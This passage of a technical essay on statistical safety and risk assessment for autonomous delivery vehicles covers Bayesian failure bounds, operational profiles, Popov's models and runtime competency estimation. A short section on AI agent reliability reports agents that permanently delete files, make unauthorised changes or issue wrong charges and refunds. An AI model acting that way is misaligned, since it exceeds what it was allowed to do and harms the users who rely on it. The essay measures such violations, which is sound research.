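It is safer to apply results from harder conditions to easier ones than the reverse. Less friction never makes it easier to stop, so if the 3,000 clean stops had been on polished snow, the team could have applied the 0.1% bound to firm snow as well. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) uses this kind of argument to apply a city's autumn and winter record to spring and summer. The roads are the same, but dangerous situations occur with different frequencies, and the assessor has to state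 a confidence, φ, that the new season is no worse.

A little doubt about φ is expensive. Zhao and colleagues imagine a car that has driven 69 million miles in city A without a death, enough for the claim above, and is about to start work in city B:

| Confidence that B is no more dangerous than A | Further death-free miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

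At 80%, the car needs more miles in B than it needed in A, partly because the engineers had a strong belief about A but can say only that B is probably no worse. Beyond a certain point, a longer clean record in A even increases the miles needed in B. An extremely good record might mean that A is an unusually easy city, in which case B could be worse than A without contradicting anything the assessor has said.

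Engineers with many sparse cells can also use the data from all the cells to estimate how failure probability varies between them, then use that distribution as the prior for each cell. For the fleet with 1,024 cells, this might give Beta(0.5, 999.5), which has a mean of 0.05%. A cell with 98 clean stops then gets an estimate of 0.046%, which is much more sensible than 1%. But a cell with three slides in 98 stops gets 0.32%, although the vehicle slid in 3.1% of them. That is a better estimate if the slides were bad luck, but it seriously understates the danger if the cell is the one that contains the polished snow. The calculation assumes that, before seeing the results, engineers had no reason to expect that cell to differ from the others. They would have had a reason to expect this of polished snow, so they should include friction in the model before they share data between cells.

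### Weighting conditions by use

Once each condition has its own failure probability, the overall figure is a weighted average:

P(failure) = Σ P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

The weights come from the operational profile, so the overall figure changes with the mix of conditions, as the delivery vehicle's average did in a hard winter. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a train that supposedly detects 99.9999% of people on the tracks, a figure that applies only to the environment where the train is expected to run.

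The same point applies to language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine questions of the first kind for each one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, and a user with the reverse ratio would see about 59%.

If the mix of conditions in a test matches the mix in use, n trials without a failure give an overall bound of 3/n, as before. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) deals with tests whose mix differs from the mix in use. Suppose a team makes 2,850 test stops on dry roads and 150 on snow, all without a failure. For a town where 5% of stops are on snow, the overall bound is 0.1%. In a hard winter, half the stops are on snow.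 In the worst case consistent with the record, all failures happen on snow, where the bound is 2% because there were only 150 test stops. The overall bound is then half of 2%, or 1%, ten times the earlier figure.

The best way to divide up the trials depends on which conditions cause failures. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) compares ordinary driving with scenario trials when only one condition causes failures. If 1,000 scenario trials are spread evenly over 20 conditions, the dangerous one gets 50. If that condition makes up 1% of ordinary driving, 1,000 ordinary trials would include it about ten times, so the scenario trials are more likely to find the fault. If it makes up 20%, the ordinary trials would include it about 200 times and are more likely to find the fault.

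### Popov's five conditions

Peter Popov of City St George's, University of London, has worked out what happens when engineers are uncertain about both the failure probabilities and the profile. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, invents five driving conditions, each with its own Beta prior for the probability of an accident per mile. The numbers are contrived, as he says himself, and describe a dreadful vehicle that crashes every few hundred miles. He looks at three profiles:

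| Condition | Prior | Mean accident probability per mile | Profile 1 | Profile 2 | Profile 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beta(2, 299) | 0.0066 | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | Beta(2, 800) | 0.0025 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | Beta(2, 1500) | 0.0013 | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | Beta(2, 1000) | 0.0020 | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| 5 | Beta(1, 400) | 0.0025 | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Overall mean | | | 0.0023 | 0.0039 | 0.0030 |

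Profiles 1 and 2 differ only in that conditions 1 and 3 exchange their shares, yet the accident probability is 69% higher under Profile 2. (Popov's text swaps these two profiles when it explains the result. The figures here follow his table.)

Popov then models uncertainty in the profile with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to several shares that add up to 100%. Its parameters act like counts of miles already driven in each condition. He chooses 10, 10, 40, 30 and 10, equivalent to 100 miles in total, which gives expected shares of 10%, 10%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The mean accident probability is 0.00229 per mile.

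Five vehicles now drive 100 miles each without an accident. The method adds the miles in each condition to the Dirichlet counts, and also uses them to update that condition's Beta distribution:

| Condition | Clean miles | Share of driving, before and after | Mean accident probability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 10% → 22.8% | 0.00664 → 0.00467 |
| 2 | 123 | 10% → 22.2% | 0.00249 → 0.00216 |
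| 3 | 109 | 40% → 24.8% | 0.00133 → 0.00124 |
| 4 | 76 | 30% → 17.7% | 0.00200 → 0.00186 |
| 5 | 65 | 10% → 12.5% | 0.00249 → 0.00215 |

(For condition 1, Popov's table prints the updated distribution as Beta(2, 326). Adding 127 clean miles to Beta(2, 299) gives Beta(2, 426), which also matches the mean he reports.)

After the test, the vehicle's estimated accident probability is lower in every condition, but the overall estimate has risen from 0.00229 to 0.00245. It rose because the test increased the estimated share of driving in condition 1, the worst condition. Condition 1 was expected to account for a tenth of driving, but the five vehicles drove a quarter of their miles in it.

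Two changes are happening at once, and calculating them separately makes the result much less mysterious:

| Overall accident probability per mile | Original profile | Updated profile |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 500 miles | 0.00229 | 0.00306 |
| After 500 clean miles | 0.00195 | 0.00245 |

The failure-free miles reduce the estimate by 15% if the original profile stays the same. The change of profile alone would raise it by 34%. Popov's figure combines both effects.

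The 500 accident-free miles were evidence of safety, because the priors and the driving conditions implied 1.6 expected accidents and about a 24% chance of none. Popov also considers the case of two accidents in the same 500 miles, one in condition 1 and one in condition 2. The estimate is then 0.00322 with the updated profile. With the original profile it is 0.00229, almost exactly its initial value, because two accidents are close to what the priors predicted for so many miles in bad conditions.

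### Should test miles change the profile?

Popov's increase is right if the vehicles were carrying passengers, because the miles are then evidence of where passengers go and should update the profile. It is not right if test engineers chose the routes, since the miles then reflect only the engineers' plans. Popov warns that the mix of conditions in testing may differ a great deal from the mix after deployment, but his example uses the same miles to update both parts of the model without checking who chose the routes.

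Updating the profile with test miles also rewards teams for testing in safe conditions. Suppose the five vehicles had driven all 500 clean miles in condition 3, the safest. The method would raise that condition's share to 90% and cut the estimated accident probability from 0.00229 to 0.00119. With the profile fixed, the estimate would fall only to 0.00216, which is reasonable because the team would have learned nothing about the other four conditions. A team that looked for failures in condition 1, as it should, would see its estimated accident probability rise.

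Test miles should update the failure probabilities, and only miles from real use should update the profile. Before deployment, the delivery team could take its profile from weather records and customer addresses. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) recommends counting conditions after deployment and pooling the counts from all running systems, because a single system's profile changes slowly. If a vehicle has driven 10,000 miles with 5% on snow and then moves to a mountain town where half its miles are snowy, snow will still make up only 9% of its total miles after another 1,000 miles. A team could avoid this lag by dropping old counts after a known change.

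The estimate also depends on the weight given to the starting profile. Popov's is weighted as 100 miles, so the 500 new miles outweigh it. If he had based the same shares on 10,000 miles, the estimate would have fallen to 0.00198. The Dirichlet update also treats the weather on each mile as an independent draw. But a vehicle might collect 127 snowy miles in two storms, which would be much weaker evidence of how often it snows than 127 miles driven on randomly chosen days.

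Popov also uses the example to argue that conservative Bayesian inference is not always conservative. He is right that the method ignores conditions and so can't account for a change in their mix, but his numerical comparison is weaker. After the 500 clean miles, he reports 54% confidence under the conservative method that the accident probability is at most 0.002, compared with 36% under his own model. The 54% appears to come from a misapplication. His prior gives 41% confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.002 and only 2.8% that it is at most 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' formula gives 54% if the 41% is assigned to 0.001, but 4.6% with the prior's 2.8%, far below Popov's 36%.

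For a claim of 0.001, the conservative method leaves the confidence at 2.8%, while Popov's model lowers it to 2.3%. The conservative method is indeed more optimistic here, but only because the vehicle in Popov's model has moved into worse conditions. His other complaint is more convincing. After two accidents, the conservative method's confidence in 0.001 falls from 2.8% to about one in 750,000, which is too extreme to be much help in deciding what to do next.

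### When trials or conditions are not independent

All these calculations assume that trials within a condition are independent. Suppose the 300 clean stops came from ten days with 30 stops each, and whether the vehicle slides depends almost entirely on that day's snow. The team then has closer to ten independent trials than 300, and the bound rises from 1% to as much as 26%. Testing on more days would lower the bound far more than adding stops to each day. Zhao and colleagues accept that independence between miles may hold only approximately, and leave the correction to future work.

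Popov makes a further assumption, that learning about one condition reveals nothing about the others. A common cause breaks it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the delivery vehicle has a hidden brake fault:

| Invented example | Chance of a slide per stop, dry road | Chance of a slide per stop, snow |
|---|---|---|
| No brake fault | 0.0000025 | 0.0005 |
| Brake fault | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Before any tests, the estimated probability of failure on snow is 0.00145. After 1,000 stops on dry roads without sliding, a fault is less likely and the estimate for snow falls to 0.00087, even though the vehicle has not been tested on snow. If the vehicle instead slides on its first dry stop, a fault is 98% likely and the estimate for snow rises to 0.0098. A model that treats road conditions as independent would leave the estimate for snow at 0.00145 in both cases.

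Pooling all the miles goes to the other extreme. Popov points out that a model with a single failure probability treats miles driven in one condition as if they had been driven in all of them. Most vehicles fall between the two extremes, because a vehicle uses the same brakes and software in every condition but faces different difficulties in each.

In a later paper, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, Popov (2025) tests how much the assumption that the five priors are independent matters. He links them with a copula, a function that correlates variables without changing their individual distributions, then draws 200,000 sets of values at each strength of correlation and computes the weighted sum of each set. The mean does not depend on the correlation, but the standard deviation doubles, from about 0.0008 with no correlation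 to about 0.0016 at a correlation of 0.9.

This makes high accident probabilities much more plausible. Under a gamma approximation with the same mean and variance as the sum, the chance that the true accident probability exceeds 0.005 rises from under half a percent to about 7%. Popov finds that correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 make little difference. He has no procedure yet for choosing the correlation. He also applies it to distributions he has already updated separately, so an accident in one condition still doesn't raise the estimate for the others the way it did in the brake example.

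### Fleet data and individual vehicles

Popov's dynamic method, proposed in the same paper, divides the data better. Every vehicle reports its miles and accidents in each condition to the manufacturer, which uses the whole fleet's record to update the five accident probabilities and sends them back. Each vehicle combines these probabilities with a profile based on its own miles, so its estimate draws on the whole fleet's accidents but still reflects the conditions it drives in.

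Vehicles 1 and 3 in his example started with the same profile and drove 100 miles each. Vehicle 1 spent 7 of its miles in the worst condition, and vehicle 3 spent 45 there. Popov shows the results as curves, and these are the corresponding means:

| Mean accident probability per mile | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No accidents, own data only | 0.00215 | 0.00300 |
| No accidents, fleet data | 0.00189 | 0.00257 |
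| Vehicle 3 has two accidents, own data only | 0.00215 | 0.00403 |
| Vehicle 3 has two accidents, fleet data | 0.00219 | 0.00343 |

With no accidents, the fleet average is 0.00245, which is a poor estimate for both vehicles. When vehicle 3 has two accidents, vehicle 1's estimate rises from 0.00189 to 0.00219, but only if the two share data. Popov suggests that a manufacturer could use such estimates to warn or stop only the vehicles whose routes make them too dangerous, instead of recalling the whole fleet, as it would today. It could also estimate the accident probability in a new region from that region's expected profile, and then test only the conditions with too little evidence.

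The method depends on each vehicle recording its conditions correctly. Suppose the delivery vehicle drives 95 dry miles for every 5 snowy ones, and its software logs 5% of the dry miles as snow. Nearly half the miles logged as snow are then dry, and the estimated failure rate on snow is about half the true one. Mislabeling even a small share of the dry miles causes a large error because the vehicle drives so few snowy miles, which matter most here.

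It also assumes that a condition means the same thing for every vehicle, which is doubtful for a label as broad as "snow". Every vehicle in the pool must also run the same software version. Otherwise, the team has to justify applying evidence from the old version to the new one, with the same kind of argument as for the two cities.

Popov looked for real data to try the method on, but found none with enough detail in American, British or German accident databases. To estimate the probability of failure on snow, engineers need to know both how many accidents a fleet had on snow and how many miles it drove there without one.

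## Calculating failure risk

A delivery vehicle that slides past its stopping point may hit a cardboard box, a parked car or a child. To calculate the risk, engineers need to know the failure probability, how often the vehicle has to make an emergency stop, how often a person is in the way, and how badly a collision would injure that person.

The calculations so far assumed one emergency stop in every 500 km. Suppose the vehicle moves to busier streets and makes one every 100 km, or 0.01 per km. As before, it fails if it needs more than 20 metres to stop on packed snow, with an invented failure probability of 0.18 at 10 m/s and 0.00023 at 7 m/s. Its failure rates are then:

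- at 10 m/s, 0.01 × 0.18 = 0.0018 failures per km, or one every 560 km
- at 7 m/s, 0.01 × 0.00023 = 0.0000023 failures per km, or one every 430,000 km

### From failures to injuries

The expected harm per kilometre is

Risk = n × Σₖ pₖ × eₖ × sₖ

where n is the number of emergency stops per km and k runs over the kinds of failure. For each kind, pₖ is the probability that it happens during a stop, eₖ is the chance that someone is exposed to it, and sₖ is the average number of serious injuries when someone is. (The earlier formula for failure risk counted e as part of the severity.)

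The delivery vehicle can fail by sliding into whatever is blocking the road or by stopping so sharply that a van runs into the back of it.

| Invented figures | p, per stop | e | s | Injuries per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides into the obstacle, from 10 m/s | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 36 |
| Van hits it from behind, at 10 m/s | 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 | 2 |
| Slides into the obstacle, from 7 m/s | 0.00023 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
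| Van hits it from behind, at 7 m/s | 0.005 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 |

Slowing down makes slides about 800 times rarer, but the total risk falls only 73-fold, from 38 to 0.52 injuries per million km. At 7 m/s, vans cause 96% of the remaining injuries. Driving even more slowly would prevent few of those, so the team might do better to fit brighter brake lights.

All four terms can depend on the state features. The number of emergency stops rises with traffic, and also with speed, because a fast vehicle has to brake hard where a slow one could coast. Friction, slope and speed affect the failure probability. The chance that someone is exposed depends on the street and the time of day, and severity depends on the impact speed and who is hit. The table uses the same n and e at both speeds, so it probably understates the benefit of slowing down.

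Multiplying averages underestimates the risk when the terms rise and fall together. Suppose half the emergency stops at 10 m/s happen on quiet streets, where p is 0.02 and e is 0.1. The other half happen on busy streets, where traffic has polished the snow and more people cross, so p is 0.34 and e is 0.3. The averages are still 0.18 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.036, but the average of the two products is 0.052. The estimated risk from slides is therefore 44% higher, at 52 injuries per million km instead of 36.

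In vehicle safety, "exposure" often has a different meaning, namely how often a scenario arises, which is n here. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies crash probability, consequences and exposure in this sense, then adds up the results over every scenario in the ODD. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by severity, exposure in the same sense, and controllability, which is how well the people involved could still avoid the harm. Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise this scheme in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, noting that controllability is an awkward idea for a vehicle without a driver and that the standard does not explicitly require adding up the risks from separate hazards. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding them up.

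Rating hazards in broad classes can also hide large differences. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) divides a depot vehicle's speeds into two bands, below 10 mph and from 10 to 25 mph. The delivery vehicle's two speeds, about 16 and 22 mph, both fall in the upper band.

### How hard the vehicle hits

A vehicle that starts braking at speed v on a surface with friction coefficient μ reaches an obstacle d metres away at a speed of

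√(v² − 2μgd).

When it brakes from 10 m/s with μ at 0.2, the delivery vehicle is still moving at √(100 − 78.5) = 4.6 m/s after 20 metres. From 7 m/s on the same snow, it stops with 7.5 metres to spare. On the polished snow described earlier, where μ is 0.11, it fails from both speeds, but it hits the obstacle at 7.5 m/s when it starts from 10 m/s and at 2.4 m/s when it starts from 7 m/s, so the faster impact has nearly ten times the energy.

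*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a risk-mitigation feature to make accidents less likely or less harmful, and slowing down does both. If harm is proportional to impact energy, slowing from 10 to 7 m/s cuts the expected harm from slides per emergency stop about 1,700-fold, roughly twice the reduction in failure probability. However, that figure assumes that friction is normally distributed. If 1% of the road is polished snow, the reduction is only 42-fold.

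### Why a component fails more often than the vehicle crashes

A camera that fails to detect obstacles usually causes no accident, because most of the time there is nothing to hit. In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) calculated how much this affects the risk of an accident. In their model, a car drives in normal traffic until a hazard appears, such as a vehicle braking ahead. The car detects the hazard at once, late or not at all. It then returns to normal traffic or has an accident, with probabilities that the researchers chose.

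The frequency of hazards comes from drone recordings of human drivers on German motorways. Hazards lasted about four seconds, with about 18 seconds between them. Over 9,100 hours, a little more than a year of non-stop driving, the car therefore meets about 1.5 million hazards. If it misses one in 10,000, it misses about 150. At the paper's lowest accident probabilities, about one missed hazard in 9,000 leads to an accident, so the expected number of accidents is about 0.017. The paper reports an accident probability of almost 2%.

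In this calculation, the perception system misses a hazard every 60 hours, but the car has an accident only once in about 550,000 hours. The paper's benchmark for human drivers is one severe accident in 100,000 hours, so the car already beats it in the model. If a developer required perception to fail no more than once in 100,000 hours, the perception system would have to be about 1,600 times more reliable than this one.

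Conversely, a component that rarely fails can still make an accident likely. Suppose the car sees every hazard, but its response leads to an accident in one hazard in a million. Over 1.5 million hazards, that rate produces about 1.5 accidents, and the paper puts the probability of at least one above 0.8. Nothing else in the model can prevent the accident once the response has failed. Engineers therefore can't judge a component's failure rate without knowing how often the vehicle depends on it and what happens when it fails.

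In the paper, how long the car overlooked a hazard had no visible effect on safety, but the model gives each overlooked hazard the same chance of causing an accident however long the delay. This finding should not be applied to braking, since a half-second delay made the delivery vehicle more than six times as likely to fail at 7 m/s.

### Hazards at intersections

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, extended the model to several driving conditions. At any moment the car is:

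- in an intersection or on the open road between intersections
- fast or slow, with the boundary at 15 m/s
- braking for a hazard or not braking

This gives eight states and 56 possible moves between them. The researchers estimated the rate of each move from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. In the model, only the four braking states can lead to an accident, which is serious if the car is fast and minor if it is slow. No suitable data existed for some other parameters, such as how often a correctly detected hazard still ends in an accident, so the researchers tried a range of values.

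| What can fail | Serious accident within 9,100 hours | Minor accident within 9,100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perception misses one hazard in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0012 |
| Driving policy fails at a rate of 0.00001 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Policy fails at 0.00001 and perception misses one hazard in 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.03 |
| Same perception, with a policy ten times better | 0.006 | 0.01 |

Missed hazards caused the most serious accidents on the open road, but at low speed they mattered more at intersections. A developer could use these results to decide where to improve perception first.

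The researchers conclude that safety depends more on the driving policy than on perception, but they compare numbers with different units. The perception figure is a probability per hazard, while the policy figure is a rate, and the results make sense only if that rate is per hour. Over a four-second hazard, 0.00001 failures per hour is roughly one failure in 100 million hazards, which is far stricter than the perception standard of one missed hazard in 1,000.

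They also describe an accident probability of just over 3% in 9,100 hours as poor safety. At the human rate they cite, 0.00001 accidents per hour, the probability over the same period would be 8.7%. The comparison with humans is unfair in any case, because the model leaves out accidents that even a perfect automated car could not avoid.

More seriously, the paper appears to set the rate of each move between states from the average time before the move, without considering how often the move happened. In the recordings, cars driving fast through an intersection without braking left that state 3,111 times, and in only 2 of those moves did they begin to brake in the intersection while still driving fast. The paper's rates would make this about one move in four. If the model uses the rates this way, it greatly exaggerates some hazards, and neither its accident probabilities nor its ranking of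 road conditions is reliable.

The model's argument for having several safeguards does not depend on those rates. If late detection makes the driving policy 100 times as likely to fail, but the car detects only one hazard in 10,000 late, then late detection adds just 1% to the number of accidents, because both failures have to occur in the same hazard. However, the argument requires late detection to be rare in dangerous conditions too. In a snowstorm, for example, snow may cover the delivery vehicle's camera when its tyres have the least grip.

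Adding a choice between dry road and snow would double the number of states to 16 and raise the number of possible moves from 56 to 240. Popov and colleagues expect no difficulty solving much larger models. Finding the data would be harder, since 7 of the original 56 moves never occurred in their recordings.

### Average harm and the worst outcomes

A thousand small accidents and one disaster count equally in expected harm if they add up to the same total. For example, two hypothetical fleets of 1,000 vehicles can both have an expected one crashed vehicle per year. In the first, each vehicle has a one-in-1,000 chance of crashing in a year, independently of the others. In the second, there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that a faulty software update makes every vehicle crash.

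| | Independent crashes | Faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Expected crashes per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of more than 10 crashes in a year | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average crashes in the worst 0.1% of years | 5.7 | 1,000 |

The last row shows what financial analysts call expected shortfall, or conditional value at risk. Unlike the average, it distinguishes the two fleets. Past crashes would probably be misleading too, because the second fleet has a 99% chance of having none in its first ten years.

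Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn about failures that share a common cause. A power cut that disables traffic signals or an overloaded phone network can affect hundreds of driverless cars at once, in ways that human drivers are unlikely to experience. Forecasts that treat crashes as independent do not account for these shared causes.

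A measure of the worst outcomes depends on the part of the distribution for which engineers have the least data, and it ignores frequent minor injuries. A team should calculate it alongside the average.

Researchers who study AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools) have run into the same problem. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of two file-management agents that both succeed at 80% of their tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other sometimes deletes documents permanently. Success rates can't tell the two apart, so the paper measures two things separately:

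- compliance, the share of tasks in which the agent breaks none of a set of rules, such as never making an unauthorised change
- harm severity, based on the worst violation in each task that contains one, with a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high

An agent's risk is its violation rate multiplied by the average weight of its violations, and its safety score is one minus that risk. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 20% of tasks scores 1 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.95. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 5% of tasks gets the same score, 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95, which is a good reason to publish the violation rate and average weight as well as the risk.

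The weights are also too close together to reflect the severity of rare disasters. Deleting a company's database counts as only four times as bad as a trivial breach, and an agent that did it in 1% of tasks would still score 0.99. Rabanser and colleagues recognise that averages can hide such cases. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a separate constraint.

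A test of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 found that, on simulated airline customer service, the newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The test can't establish how rare serious violations are, because each model attempted only 26 tasks, five times each. Even if those 130 trials were independent and none had a serious violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of one per trial would be 2.3%. Another language model judged the violations, and it can make mistakes.

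### Who bears the risk

A lower total can also hide an increase for some people. Suppose an update makes the delivery vehicle brake more gently at 7 m/s. Vans now hit it less often, but it slides into more pedestrians:

| Invented injuries per million km | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| People in vans | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrians | 0.023 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.32 |

The total falls by 39%, but the risk to pedestrians rises fivefold. Koopman and Widen argue that the public is unlikely to accept such a transfer of risk, especially onto people who are already vulnerable, such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. They consider a lower total than that of human drivers to be necessary but not sufficient.

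Koopman and Widen's second objection is about negligence. They imagine driverless cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Courts judge a driver on the facts of the particular crash, and a driver who has saved many lives is still guilty of killing someone by running a red light. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computers. Tesla has in fact had to recall cars that it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A competency model will leave out this behaviour unless its definition of failure includes breaking a traffic rule, even when nobody gets hurt.

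They also object to excluding crashes that were the other driver's fault. A robotaxi that keeps braking for no reason might never be legally at fault when cars run into it, yet have twice as many rear-end crashes as a human driver. They would compare both the vehicle's at-fault crashes and its total crashes with the human record.

Koopman and Widen's best argument is that comparing death rates can credit the automated driver with safety that comes from the car's other equipment. Suppose automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The automated driver could be worse than a person driving the same car, and the death rate would still be lower. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". It matters even to someone who cares only about total deaths, because if the automated driver is worse,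 keeping the emergency braking and letting a person drive would save more lives. The mix of roads can distort the comparison in the same way. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times that on the safest.

The argument for comparing net risk is that it counts an injury the same whoever suffers it. Koopman and Widen quote another researcher's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. Rejecting that vehicle would save the 100 pedestrians but lead to the deaths of 1,000 car occupants, whose lives matter just as much even though nobody can name them in advance. A German government ethics commission made a net reduction in harm a condition for licensing automated cars. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* adds the practical reason that road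 authorities need a result they can explain to politicians and the public.

A rule that no group may face more risk is also hard to apply, because people belong to many groups. If a regulator tests 20 independent groups for an increase, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nobody's true risk has changed. The regulator therefore has to choose a small number of groups before seeing the data.

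Koopman and Widen accept that limiting risk transfer may reduce the total benefit. They would therefore replace the single target with a set of constraints, including one on net risk and another on the treatment of particular groups. The disagreement is over whether a large gain for some people can justify a smaller loss for others, which no risk calculation can settle. But if the delivery team calculates risk for each group, it can find the conflict early enough to change the design. It might, for instance, keep the gentler braking and lower the speed limit on streets with many pedestrians.

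## Predicting competency during operation

Engineers can calculate all the failure probabilities so far before a vehicle leaves the depot. The vehicle can also use them on the road, by repeating four steps:

1. Sense the conditions.
2. Estimate its competency for each action it could take.
3. Compare each estimate with a limit.
4. Continue, slow down, take another route or stop.

Suppose the delivery vehicle is on packed snow and approaching a 5% downhill slope. Its limit is one failure in 1,000 emergency stops. With the earlier invented friction, a half-second delay and 20 metres to stop in, the estimates are:

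| Speed | Failure probability on a level road | Failure probability on the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s | 0.0015 | 0.024 |
| 6 m/s | 0.00006 | 0.0023 |
| 5 m/s | 0.000003 | 0.0002 |

The vehicle can drive at 6 m/s on level ground, but it has to slow to 5 m/s before the slope begins. If it would exceed the limit even at walking pace, it would look for another street, and if there were none, it would stop and call the dispatcher. Stopping needs a risk estimate too, because a vehicle standing in a snowy lane endangers approaching traffic.

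*Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (Reuter, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) presents a small neural network that predicts how far a vehicle will stray sideways from its path during a manoeuvre, given which parts have failed. The simulated vehicle can drive, brake and steer each wheel separately, so it can often keep going after a part fails. An average lane leaves 0.675 metres to spare on each side, and the planner can rule out manoeuvres predicted to exceed that margin. One of its remaining options is to stop in the lane.

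A safe action can still make a mission fail, for example by taking the vehicle down a street from which it can't reach the customer. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts the effects of commands and rejects those that would be unsafe or make the mission impossible. In simulated driving, conventional safety monitors did not detect commands that were safe but made the mission impossible. The new monitor's success depended on detecting the problem early and having a workable alternative.

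Some estimates arrive too late to act on. In a simulation from *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a parked ambulance partly hid a stop sign on a rainy night. The car needed 25.55 metres to stop, but at that distance its perception models put the probability of a stop sign near zero, far below the required 0.75. The probability rose only after the car had driven closer. A monitor that checked only the car's confidence in the signs it had detected would have found nothing wrong, because the probability is also near zero on a road without a stop sign. The car would have to infer from the darkness and rain that it might be missing signs.

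### Four kinds of estimate

Researchers have tried several ways of carrying out the second step, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Basis of the estimate | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned conditions | How well the system performed in similar conditions in past data | Conditions that are not in the data |
| Simulated outcomes | How simulated runs of the coming task turn out | Anything the simulator gets wrong |
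| Image familiarity | How closely a camera image resembles the training images | Dangers that look familiar, such as ice under snow |
| Training coverage | How often similar scenes occurred in training | Whether the system learned to handle them |

Only simulated outcomes account for what the vehicle is about to do. The others describe its current situation, so they would give the delivery vehicle the same estimate at 5 m/s and 10 m/s unless speed were one of the conditions.

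### Learned conditions

BAE Systems, one of the contractors on DARPA's competency programme, produced an early example. Planer and Sierchio (2022), in *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, describe a neural network that estimated the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The car needed to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

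A second program then learned which conditions affected the network's accuracy and its "strategy", the paper's term for a group of similar patterns of activity inside the network. The program predicts both from a new image. If the network switches in the dark to a strategy it normally uses only in sunshine, it is probably misreading the scene.

| Claim | What it measures | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
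| Coverage | Whether the program identifies the conditions that control competency | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Whether it predicts the network's strategy | 90% for a single strategy, 100% for a spread of likely strategies |
| Fidelity | Whether performance falls within the predicted band | 80% for a summary of a few conditions, 99% with all the learned conditions |

None of these is the probability of a collision. The program could predict the network's strategy correctly every time even if the network's distance estimates were all wrong.

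The larger weakness is that the team measured the network's competency on its training images. Networks usually do better on images they have already seen. If this one misjudged 1% of its training images and 5% of new ones, a competency model learned from the training images would predict only a fifth of the error rate on new images, but it would look accurate when checked against the training images. The 40,000 images left out of training could have given a fairer measure. The paper doesn't state which images its three scores come from.

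### Simulated outcomes

A vehicle with a good enough simulator can simulate a task before starting it to assess the likely outcome. Outcome assessment is one of five factors in the self-assessment framework of Israelsen and colleagues. The others are the quality of the system's planning, the quality of its model of the world, how well its aims match the user's, and its past experience.

Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied a version called generalized outcome assessment to a small uncrewed aircraft. It works like this:

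1. Simulate the mission many times.
2. Record the outcome of interest, such as the number of targets visited.
3. Rank the outcomes from worst to best, and ask the user for the lowest acceptable one, z*.
4. Add up the successes, weighting each by its margin: U = Σ (z − z* + 1) P(z) for outcomes at or above z*.
5. Add up the failures, weighting each by its shortfall: L = Σ (z* − z) P(z) for outcomes below z*.
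6. Report (U − L)/(U + L), which runs from −1 to 1.

The resulting score can then be converted to a label, such as "very good" confidence for scores above 0.5, "good" for scores from 0.2 to 0.5, and "very bad" for scores below −0.5.

The score is weighted, so it is not a probability of success. Suppose a user wants an aircraft to visit at least three targets. Aircraft A visits exactly three in 90% of simulated missions and none in the other 10%. Aircraft B visits six in 70% and two in 30%.

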